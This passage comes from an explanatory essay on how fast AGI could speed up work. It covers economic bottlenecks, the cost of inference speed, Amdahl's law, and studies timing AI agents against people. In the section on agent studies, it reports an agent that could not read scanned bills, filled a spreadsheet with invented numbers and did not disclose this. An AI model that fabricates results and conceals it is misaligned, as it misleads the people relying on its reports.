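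Some barriers have also fallen quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor report that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Their use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use them. Most people had ignored the menu for selecting a model, and the product change largely removed that obstacle. Other barriers, such as a hospital's liability rules, would be harder to remove.

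Adoption is probably a weaker limit on AI research than on medicine or law, since AI companies can use their own systems without persuading customers or regulators. Chan and colleagues report that some research staff at these companies now delegate all their coding to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this changes the outcome, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI system and it can't remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

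### Shulman's reply

Shulman's example of the human "computers" also illustrates bottlenecks. In the production formula, L was arithmetic and K included all other work, so extra arithmetic soon reached a limit on how much it could raise output.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares this with population growth. Doubling computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about 15%. Doubling a country's population at least doubles its output, once the country has had time to build the equipment the added people need. He gives the example of Japan, which has a large population and is rich despite having few natural resources per person.

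Shulman expects the return on a doubling of computing power to rise from a fifth of a doubling to a full doubling or more if AI can replace people broadly, because such AI would add every kind of work at once, as extra people do. On this view, slow growth today is weak evidence about AGI, because current computers can do only some of the tasks in the economy.

He adds that the world has had very little computing power compared with human brains. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips matches one brain, making 10 million of them a year adds the equivalent of only about 0.1% of the world's 8 billion human brains.

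Adding an AGI in a data centre is not fully comparable to adding a person, because the AGI can think but can't do physical work. If AI did every cognitive task equally well, no cognitive task would delay the others, but a shortage of machines and materials could still delay them all. Shulman thinks robots could do the physical work. He expects AI to solve the problem of controlling them, after which AI systems could build factories, power stations and more robots, and capital (K) would grow too.

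Shulman also responds to the objection that permits and regulations would slow this down. He expects more places to allow construction when the profits are much higher. Cities such as San Francisco and New York restrict building so tightly that housing there costs several times what it costs to construct, but China and Dubai have built whole cities very quickly. His argument works better for factories than for hospitals or courts, because a factory can move to a country that allows it, while a patient in California needs a treatment that is legal in California.

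### The disputed premise

Shulman and the sceptics can use the same formula and agree on every advantage AI has over people. They disagree about whether the other inputs will stay scarce as cognitive labour grows. In the example with r = −0.5, multiplying L by 100 gives 3.3 times the output if K stays at 1. If K also rises tenfold, output rises 23-fold, and if K rises 100-fold, so does output.

Shulman thinks AI would produce the missing inputs itself. In AI research, AI systems would learn more from each experiment or design better chips to run more of them. In the wider economy, robots would build the equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many of the missing inputs are decisions by people and institutions, which robots can't supply.

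The answer may depend on how far ahead a forecaster is looking. Shulman's comparison with population allows time for countries to build equipment, while the formula's fourfold ceiling assumes that they have built none. Forecasters should probably stay close to the ceiling for the first year after AGI, but they have much less reason to do so for a date twenty years later.

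## How fast AI can think, and what speed costs

Estimates of how fast an AI system could think range from about ten times human speed to a million times. The highest come from comparing chips with neurons, as Bostrom did. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) writes that microprocessors operate between a million and a billion times faster than neurons, and that AI systems could think that much faster than people, "all else being equal". At the lower figure, which he uses to be conservative, an AI that paused for one second before speaking would have the equivalent of 11 days to plan its remark.

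The ratio compares single components, but the brain makes up for its slow neurons by using about 86 billion of them at once. Erdil and Besiroglu used a best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain's total computing rate, which is about the rate of Nvidia's H100 chip. So the two may do about the same amount of computation per second, even though the chip's parts switch millions of times faster than neurons fire.

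A language model performs about two operations per parameter for every token, which is about three quarters of a word. A model with 50 billion parameters therefore needs 100 billion operations per token. A processor that ran at two billion cycles a second and did one operation per cycle would take 50 seconds to produce each token. An H100 chip does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, which is less exact but faster than higher precision. It could do the calculation in 50 microseconds, or produce 20,000 tokens a second if it only had to do arithmetic.

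### One token at a time

A language model writes its answer in order. It processes the text so far, calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. An instance normally can't begin the tenth token until it has the ninth, because the ninth is part of the text it has to process.

For each new token, the chip has to move the model's parameters from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Those circuits have room for only a tiny part of the model at once, so the chip must read all the parameters again for the next token. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, sets a minimum time:

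time per token ≥ bytes of active parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters are divided into groups called experts, and the model uses only a few experts for each token. Other models use all their parameters for every token.

Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters of one byte each and runs on one H100, which reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second:

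50 billion ÷ 3.35 trillion ≈ 0.015 seconds

The chip takes 15 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens a second. Reading the parameters takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic.

An operator can speed this up by dividing the model among several chips. Eight H100s would each read an eighth of the parameters, raising the limit to about 540 tokens a second. But the chips would also have to exchange and combine partial results after each large calculation, and a typical model performs four of these in sequence in each of its many layers. A model with 60 layers therefore needs 240 rounds of calculation and exchange for every token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) estimates how long the exchanges take, and the table applies these estimates to the example.

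| Number of H100s | Reading parameters | Starting calculations and exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9 ms | 1.0 ms | 63 |
| 8 | 1.9 ms | 3.1 ms | 200 |
| 64 | 0.2 ms | 6.7 ms | 144 |

With eight chips, the delays cut the speed from 540 tokens a second to about 200. Sixty-four chips are slower than eight, because H100s usually come in machines of eight and messages between machines take longer. A real system would be slower still, since chips don't quite reach their advertised bandwidth.

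Erdil concludes that communication delays limit speed more than memory bandwidth does, at least when the text is short. Doubling the bandwidth alone would cut the time per token by about 20% at most. Groq's chips can read memory about 24 times as fast as an Nvidia H100, but they ran models only two to three times as fast as the quickest service using Nvidia chips. For five well-known models on H100s, Erdil calculates maximum speeds of 106 to 215 tokens a second, even if the operator ignores cost.

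### More than one token per pass

Reading a model's parameters takes so much longer than doing arithmetic with them that the model can check several tokens in almost the time it needs to produce one. A small draft model or an extra module attached to the main model first guesses the next few tokens, using less compute than the main model would. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, the Chinese company DeepSeek offers such a module with the larger of its two latest models. The main model then checks all the guesses together and keeps those before the first one it rejects. The rule for rejecting guesses ensures that the text is statistically the same as if the main model had written it alone.

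The gain depends on how good the guesses are. If the main model has an 80% chance of accepting each guess, Erdil's formula gives an average of 3.4 tokens per pass from five guesses. Each additional guess would add less than the one before, and the average could never exceed five tokens.

Diffusion models start with a rough version of a whole block of text and revise all of it in each pass, so 100 tokens might take 20 passes instead of the 100 needed by a model that writes one token at a time. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* measured one diffusion model, Mercury 2.5, at 1,178 tokens a second in early November 2026. The leaderboard gave Mercury 2.5 no intelligence score, so it doesn't show how capable the model is compared with slower ones.

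Designers can also shorten each pass. Google's PaLM models ran two parts of each layer at the same time, which can reduce the number of calculations done in sequence from four to two. In the example with eight chips, that would raise the speed from 200 to about 290 tokens a second. Storing each parameter in half a byte would raise it from 200 to about 250, though less precise parameters can make a model's answers worse.

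### Why speed costs more

When an H100 in the example serves one user, its arithmetic circuits are idle for more than 99% of the time. Operators use this spare capacity by batching, where the chip reads the parameters once and uses them to calculate the next token for many users. The chip could serve about 300 users before the arithmetic took as long as the reading. Each user would still get 67 tokens a second, and total throughput would rise from 67 to 20,000.

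Batching greatly reduces the cost of tokens. At the rental price Erdil assumes, $2 an hour for an H100, a million tokens would cost about $8.30 with one user and 3 cents with 300. Adding users beyond 300 would slow everyone down without making the tokens any cheaper.

Savings in practice are smaller. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost 2.6-fold, where ideal batching would have cut it sixfold. One likely reason is that a model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and the chip rereads them for each new token. Users can share the model's parameters but not these stored results. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that the stored results for a text of 100,000 tokens take up 36 gigabytes and the model takes up 244. With more than seven such users, the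 chips spend longer reading stored results than parameters.

Batching also reduces the benefit of a mixture-of-experts design, because different users' tokens use different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, a single token uses about 3% of the experts, but a batch of 100 tokens uses about 96%. A busy server therefore reads nearly the whole model in every pass.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, close to the 50 billion in the example. At one byte each, all 1.6 trillion would fill the memory of 20 H100s. If those chips served one user and lost no time to communication, they could read the active parameters fast enough to generate more than 1,300 tokens a second. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports an actual speed of 78 tokens a second.

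An operator who wants to serve each user faster can put fewer users in each batch, or divide the model among more chips, which then spend more time waiting for one another. In the example, going from one chip to eight makes each user's tokens arrive 3.2 times as fast but uses 2.5 times as much chip time per token. These figures assume the batches stay full. In practice the operator would probably have to shrink them, because larger batches create more traffic between the chips, and the chip time per token would rise further.

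The last gains in speed are the most expensive. Erdil finds that 54 H100s could serve an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to a batch of 247 users at 116 tokens a second each, for $1.10 per million tokens. His highest speed for this model is 215 tokens a second, for a single user on 14 chips. At the same rental price, this costs about $36 per million tokens, 33 times as much for less than twice the speed.

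Better hardware could greatly reduce this premium. Erdil notes that if chips could exchange results without delay, an operator could in principle quadruple the speed each time the cost per token doubled.

### Fast modes and specialised chips

AI companies sell extra speed as a separate service. Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that it ran 2.5 times as fast for six times the price, at $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. Prices have since fallen. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a guide for users of its coding tool, listed $40 for Opus 5.5 and $80 for Fable 5.2, both at up to 2.5 times the standard speed.

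OpenAI claims the same increase for its own service. Its *Fast mode for API Customers* listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $60 per million output tokens at the end of July 2026. In autumn 2026, *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, a page from the reseller Vercel, listed the newer GPT-6 Astra at $100. That is twice the standard price of $50 that Vaughan (2026) reported in September in *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI*.

These prices include profit, so they only roughly indicate what speed costs the operator. Speed may also be worth much more than these prices to some customers. Erdil best matched the speeds and prices that providers offered in 2024 by assuming that a token's value rises with the cube of its speed. On that assumption, a token that arrives 2.5 times as fast is worth nearly 16 times as much.

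That may be true for a programmer waiting for each reply, but Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks. According to the developers' version of Anthropic's *Fast mode*, fast mode isn't available for jobs submitted in bulk, and it speeds up the output more than the wait for the first token. The employer of an AGI that worked for days without supervision might well choose the slower, cheaper service.

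Specialised chips can run models much faster. Cerebras makes chips about the size of a dinner plate, with memory right beside the arithmetic circuits, so the parameters travel a much shorter distance. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced in February that a small coding model was running on these chips at more than 1,000 tokens a second. Six months later, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, ran at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras (2026) gives the same maximum. Both companies have a commercial interest in reporting a high figure. OpenAI announced no price and offered the service only to selected customers.

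Operators can also run their existing models faster. The vLLM team, which develops open-source software for running language models, reports a deployment of DeepSeek V3.2 that gave each user up to 230 tokens a second. Most providers of the same model reported less than a quarter of that speed. A model's usual speed is therefore partly a commercial choice.

### Human speeds in tokens

Human speeds can be converted to tokens per second for comparison. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review *How many words do we read per minute?* estimates that people read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute and read aloud at 183. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), by Dhakal and colleagues, found an average typing speed of 52 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers. At three quarters of a word per token, people read silently at about 5.3 tokens a second, read aloud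 at 4.1 and type at 1.2.

The table compares four leading models with these speeds, using figures that Artificial Analysis published in early November 2026. "Max" and "high" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of typing speed | Multiple of speaking speed | Seconds before the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 58 | 16 | 348 |
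| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | 77 | 22 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 81 | 23 | 627 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 139 | 120 | 34 | 452 |

GPT-6 Astra's speed matches the worked example's 67 tokens a second by coincidence, so it isn't evidence that the model has 50 billion active parameters. At its maximum of 750 tokens a second, OpenAI's Ultrafast service would be about 650 times as fast as a person typing and 180 times as fast as a person speaking.

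Some other models are faster, but the ones with intelligence scores are much less capable. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the fastest model with a score, produces 428 tokens a second but scores 14, while Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60. Celeris-1, the fastest of all, produces 1,581 tokens a second but has no score.

AI has a much larger advantage in reading than in writing, because a model can process many tokens at once when the text already exists. Erdil expects chips to use half or more of their arithmetic capacity for this work. At half capacity, one H100 in the example would read about 10,000 tokens a second, or nearly 1,900 times as fast as a person. It would finish a 100,000-word novel in about 13 seconds, while a person would need seven hours. The real time would be somewhat longer, because relating each token to all the earlier ones takes extra arithmetic.

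### Why tokens per second isn't thinking speed

Claude Sonnet 5.5 produces tokens twice as fast as GPT-6 Astra but takes about 100 seconds longer to begin its answer. Both models reason in text before answering, while the user waits. Astra takes 348 seconds to begin, and at 67 tokens a second it could write about 23,000 tokens, or 17,500 words, in that time. On its lowest reasoning setting, Astra begins after 2.6 seconds, but it produces only 50 tokens a second and scores 43 instead of 57.

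How long a problem takes therefore depends on two quantities:

time = tokens needed ÷ tokens per second

Suppose a person solves a problem in 10 minutes. An AI that writes 67 tokens a second and needs 1,000 tokens would finish in 15 seconds, 40 times as fast. If it needed 20,000 tokens, it would take five minutes and be only twice as fast. With 100,000 tokens, it would take 25 minutes and be slower than the person.

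An AI may need many more words than a person, because a lot of human thinking isn't verbal. A chess player can see that a move loses a piece without describing the position, and a mechanic may recognise a fault from the sound of an engine. On other tasks the AI may need fewer words. A translator might draft a difficult sentence three times, while a model produces a good version on its first attempt with no written reasoning. Even a correct count of tokens would leave out the time an AI spends waiting for tools, tests and other people.

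### What multiple of human speed the evidence supports

These measurements don't support a multiple of a million. An AI that produced words a million times as fast as people speak would need to generate about 4 million tokens a second, more than 5,000 times the maximum speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast service. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes a much smaller claim, that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than humans. One leading model on specialised chips already writes at close to that speed. Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed fits the standard services well if it refers to producing text.

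Speech is probably a fairer comparison for thinking than typing is, because typing speed depends so much on the fingers. The leading models in the table write 16 to 34 times as fast as people speak. To estimate how much faster an AI thinks than a person, a forecaster could start from about 20 and divide by the number of words the AI needs for each word the person would need when thinking aloud. An AI that needed twice as many words would then think about 10 times as fast, and one that needed 20 times as many would have no speed advantage. Researchers could estimate this ratio by asking experts to talk through a set of problems and comparing the length of the transcripts with that of the models' reasoning.

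The claim that today's models think 100 times as fast as people is hard to defend until someone measures it. The multiple could easily be below 10 on problems where a model writes tens of thousands of tokens before answering. For example, if an expert needs half an hour for a problem and the model needs 20,000 tokens at 67 tokens a second, the model takes about five minutes, which is only six times as fast.

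The first AGI could be slower than today's models if it has to be much larger. Erdil finds that for models that use all their parameters for every token, speed falls roughly with the square root of size, so a model 100 times as large would run at a tenth of the speed on the same hardware. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. The 540-billion-parameter version took 32 milliseconds per token at its fastest, eight times as long as the 8-billion-parameter version. Over three generations of Nvidia chips, each generation raised speed by about 25% at a given cost. At that rate, making up for a hundredfold increase in size would take about ten generations. Specialised chips might do it much sooner, since OpenAI's move to Cerebras chips increased the speed of one model up to 14-fold.

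Fast-mode prices also suggest roughly how many copies a developer would give up for extra speed. Suppose a developer can afford to run 100 million AGIs at standard speed, and a fast mode makes each one 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token. The same budget then buys half as many tokens, and each AGI uses them 2.5 times as fast, so the developer can run only 20 million AGIs. Together they produce half as much as the original 100 million, so the developer would choose fast mode only if getting results sooner was worth the lost output.

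## When faster thinking finishes work sooner

An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person will finish a job 50 times as fast only if the whole job consists of thinking. Suppose a job takes a person nine days of thinking and one day of waiting for a laboratory result. The AI would do the thinking in a little over four hours, but it would still wait a day for the laboratory. It would need 1.18 days in total, so it would finish about 8.5 times as fast as the person.

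Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show how little some programs gain from extra processors. If thinking takes up a share f of a job's time and becomes s times as fast, then:

speedup of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of time spent thinking (f) | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 50 times as fast | No limit on speed |
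|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |

Going from 10 to 50 times human thinking speed barely speeds up a job that is half thinking, but it gets a job that is 99% thinking done nearly four times as fast. The formula is the same as the earlier production function with r = −1, applied to one job instead of a whole economy.

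Several kinds of step take as long for a fast thinker as for a slow one:

- Experiments. A cell culture grows at its own pace, and a new way of training AI may need weeks of chip time to test.
- Physical work, such as fitting a pipe or shipping a part.
- Waiting for someone to answer a question, sign a contract or approve a budget.
- Checking, where only a person or a period of real use can show whether the result is right.
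- Other computing. A programmer has to wait while a computer builds the program and runs its tests.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the wait for training as a major obstacle to rapid progress in AI research, because each new generation of AI could take months to train. Suppose a company needs a year to produce a new model, including three months of training. Researchers who thought 50 times as fast would still need slightly more than three months.

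The law applies only if the rest of the job stays the same. An AI could speed up the job more than the law predicts if it made some slow steps unnecessary. If better planning halved the laboratory wait in the ten-day job, the AI would finish nearly 15 times as fast as the person. The AI could speed up the job less than predicted if people had to check its work more carefully than a colleague's.

### Agents and people on the same tasks

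Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, timed people and AI agents (AI systems that can operate a computer through the many steps of a task) on the same 16 tasks. These included checking attendance records, matching invoices and designing a company's web page. To choose the tasks, the researchers started from a US government database of 923 occupations and picked the 287 that involve suitable computer work. They then identified five skills that these occupations share: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They estimated that these skills cover 71.9% of the daily tasks in those occupations.

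For each task, they hired three qualified freelancers, 48 people in all, who could use any software they liked. Four agents also attempted every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A program then graded the work at several checkpoints.

On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude (90.4% less).

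Thinking speed probably explains only part of the difference in time. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even to draw a logo, while the freelancers often worked by hand in applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. A person who wrote a script to clean up a spreadsheet would also finish sooner than someone who edited it cell by cell.

The agents' work was much worse, with an average success rate of 47.3% compared with 84.6% for the freelancers. The best agent reached 53.0%. Some failures were hard to spot. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills filled a spreadsheet with plausible numbers and didn't mention that it had made them up.

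The time and cost figures leave out human checking, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be necessary. Suppose a task takes a person 100 minutes and an agent 12. If a person spends 20 minutes checking the result, the total is 32 minutes, so using the agent is only about three times as fast. If half the results are wrong and the person redoes those tasks from scratch, the average rises to 82 minutes.

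The study has some evidence of this. Freelancers who handed a whole task to an AI tool were 17.7% slower than those who used no AI, partly because they had to review and debug what the tool produced. Those who used AI for single steps were 24.3% faster. But only about a dozen of the 48 freelancers used AI, and about three of them handed over the whole task, so the slowdown could easily be due to chance.

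These agents are also out of date. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and current models would probably succeed much more often. People would then spend less time on repairs, but they would still need a way to tell which results are wrong.

### More code than anyone can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers newer tools. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that another engineer normally reviews before they are merged. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

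AI probably caused only part of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate what would have happened anyway. Their main estimate is that AI increased each developer's output by 46%. They consider the company close to a best case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code. In older parts of the code, the gain was about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

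Developers submitted more pull requests, but each one took longer to finish. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, and after adjusting for size, those written with AI took 22% longer from the first saved change to the final decision. The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

The company coped by automating much of the checking. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. In terms of Amdahl's law, the company moved part of a slow human step into the fast part of the job. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, but He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain.

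A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), tested how much of the speed developers gain from AI tools carries through to finished software. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a whole day. The study used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

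| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30%. If Amdahl's law applied exactly, these increases would mean that coding had been just over a third of the work behind a release.

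Demirer and colleagues find that the human stages limited the gains from AI even more than Amdahl's law predicts. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort needed at the next stage, whereas Amdahl's law corresponds to 0.5. Queues are one possible reason. In Amdahl's law, slow steps take as long as they did before, but a reviewer who receives twice as many requests takes longer to reach each one.

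Counting releases may understate the benefit, because one release can contain more new features than another. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. But the gains look no larger at later stages. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately overall, while total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

### A year's work in 11 days

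One project that did finish much sooner was the translation of Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In May 2026, Bun's creator used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that this took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the AI about 33 times as fast.

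The job suited AI unusually well because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had an automated test suite that made more than a million checks. Few projects start with such a complete definition of what counts as correct. Sumner also spent about three hours planning with Claude, then monitored the work for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

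The 11 days ended when Sumner merged the new code, before its release. Anthropic's coding tool began using it 34 days later, on 17 June. Willison found signs of the new version in his copy of the tool while Bun's latest public release was still the old one. If a human team had also needed 34 days after merging, the comparison would be 399 days against 45, a ratio of about nine to one.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. His estimate for a human team is a guess, and he says he would never have started the project without AI. The translation also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

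### One fast worker or many slow ones

The Bun project was fast mostly because many instances of Claude worked long hours. At its peak, about 64 were working at once. If all 64 ran for the full 11 days, they would have worked about 16,900 hours. Three engineers working 40 hours a week would put in about 6,200 hours in a year. On Sumner's estimate, each instance would have done in an hour what an engineer does in about 22 minutes.

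The instances also wrote slowly on average. They produced 690 million tokens in 11 days, which is about 11 tokens a second each if all 64 ran throughout. Leading models can write several times as fast, so the instances probably spent most of their time reading or waiting.

Many instances could help because the job divided easily into 1,448 files. But within about two minutes of starting on the full set, instances that shared a folder began setting aside and discarding one another's unfinished changes, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that did this.

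Other jobs can't be divided like this. A proof might have 50 steps, each of which takes a person a day and can't start until the one before is finished. Fifty people would still need 50 days, but one worker who thought 50 times as fast would finish in a day. If the job were instead to translate 50 unrelated documents, the fast worker and the 50 people would finish at the same time.

For work that is purely thinking, one worker at 50 times the speed is at least as useful as 50 ordinary workers of the same ability. The fast worker can switch between 50 jobs and advance each at normal speed, while 50 ordinary workers often can't split up one job and finish it in a fiftieth of the time. An operator has to weigh this advantage against the higher cost of running a model fast.

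Research suffers from a further problem when more people join. Two teams may unknowingly try the same idea, and people working in parallel can't learn from results that the others don't have yet. Forecasters often represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. With a power of 0.3, having 50 times as many researchers is only 3.2 times as useful:

50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

Making each researcher 50 times as fast avoids this penalty, because each one can learn from the last result before starting the next attempt. The researchers may still have to wait for experiments.

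### The slow-corporation thought experiment

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland consider how much AI research would speed up if researchers were faster but had the same computing power for experiments. They approach this by asking what would happen if researchers were slower, and compare three imaginary companies. Each company has the same total computing power, equal to 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a year.

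| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix at a leading AI company | Equal to the world's 100 best |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI takes over its research, with 200,000 AI researchers who each do 50 years of work in a year. SlowCorp's staff have only a week to use the same computing power.

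Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. He argues that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should help at least as much as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. AutomatedCorp would then progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to be barely faster, has to explain why the two steps differ.

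The 50-fold speed already includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, so multiplying it by the extra hours would count them twice. The remaining factor of about 17 comes from faster thinking and better coordination. If speed were AutomatedCorp's only advantage, the best guess of 20 would imply, by Amdahl's law, that about 97% of the work is thinking rather than waiting. However, better researchers might also need fewer experiments.

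The main objection is that losing labour can hurt much more than gaining it helps. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this with growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow far less, but a farm with a hundred times as much would hardly grow more. Likewise, in the earlier production formula with a = 0.5 and r = −0.5, cutting labour to a fiftieth reduces output about 16-fold, while multiplying labour by 50 only triples it.

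They reply that this asymmetry depends on labour and computing power being in balance today, and they see no reason to expect that balance. The computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and researchers have kept finding uses for it. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people. These aliens would find NormalCorp as extreme as we find AutomatedCorp, and might wrongly conclude that thinking faster would bring little benefit.

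A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that the number of large experiments is what matters, as in one version of Whitfill and Wu's model, and that this number has not grown in the same way. The reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models and run many more experiments near that size. This might mean training with 1,000 times less computation, equivalent to about four years of better algorithms according to the reply. The commenter accepted that this could work, but doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on something as weak as GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

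Other readers thought SlowCorp would do badly partly because today's research methods suit today's mix of staff and chips. A company that had always had little labour and plenty of computing power would have developed different methods. If so, people's intuitions about SlowCorp exaggerate how much labour matters. Greenblatt and Lifland also accept that a week is an unnaturally short time for people to get anything done.

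The thought experiment makes a large speedup harder to dismiss, but the 10 and the 20 are still guesses. Someone who thinks large experiments are the scarce input can expect a much smaller speedup without contradiction.

### Where speed helps most

Serial speed should help most with long chains of reasoning in which a computer can check each step within seconds. A mathematician writing a proof in a formal language can have software verify every line, and a programmer looking for a bug can rerun a short test after each attempt. If checking takes 2% of the time, thinking 50 times as fast would finish the whole job about 25 times as fast.

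Speed matters less for work that divides into independent pieces, because an operator can finish it just as soon by running more copies of the model. A law firm with 10,000 documents to search could give each one to a separate copy running at the cheapest speed available.

Faster thinking does little to shorten jobs made up mostly of waiting. If a drug takes one year to plan and analyse and six years to test on patients, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast would cut the total from seven years to just over six. The same AI might be far more valuable to a company under cyberattack, where engineers have to work out what the intruder is doing and a correct answer tomorrow may be too late.

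## Schooling, sleep, leisure and retirement

People spend only about a tenth of their hours at work. An AGI that thought at human speed could therefore do several times as much work in a year, if it had useful tasks around the clock and its training didn't use up the gain.

### How much of life people spend working

About 3.6 billion people have jobs, based on an International Labour Organization forecast that 186 million people, or 4.9% of everyone who has a job or wants one, will be out of work this year (UN News, 2026). People with jobs work 43 hours a week on average, according to the IMF's *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026), or about 2,100 hours a year if they take three weeks off.

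3.6 billion workers × 2,100 hours ≈ 7.6 trillion hours a year

The world's 8.3 billion people live through about 73 trillion hours a year and spend about 10% of them working. Ten billion AGIs running continuously would work 87.6 trillion hours a year, almost 12 times as many as all human workers. If the 43 hours already account for holidays, humans work 8 trillion hours a year and the AGIs would work 11 times as many.

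| Source of the difference | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| There are more AGIs than people | 10 billion ÷ 8.3 billion | 1.2 |
| Every AGI works | 8.3 billion ÷ 3.6 billion | 2.3 |
| AGIs work every hour of the year | 8,760 ÷ 2,100 | 4.2 |
| All three together | 1.2 × 2.3 × 4.2 | 11.6 |

Only the second and third rows involve the advantages in Davidson's footnote. Together they come to 9.6, a little more than the 8.4 in the hypothetical town.

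Schooling and retirement explain only part of the factor of 2.3. The IMF says 59% of people aged 15 and over have jobs, which implies about 6.1 billion people of that age and 2.2 billion children under 15. The 2.5 billion people aged 15 and over without jobs include students and pensioners, but also many people who do unpaid work in the home. NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* gives an employment rate of 71% for men and 47% for women. If women had jobs at the same rate as men, roughly 700 million more people would be employed, and the factor would fall from 2.3 to 1.9.

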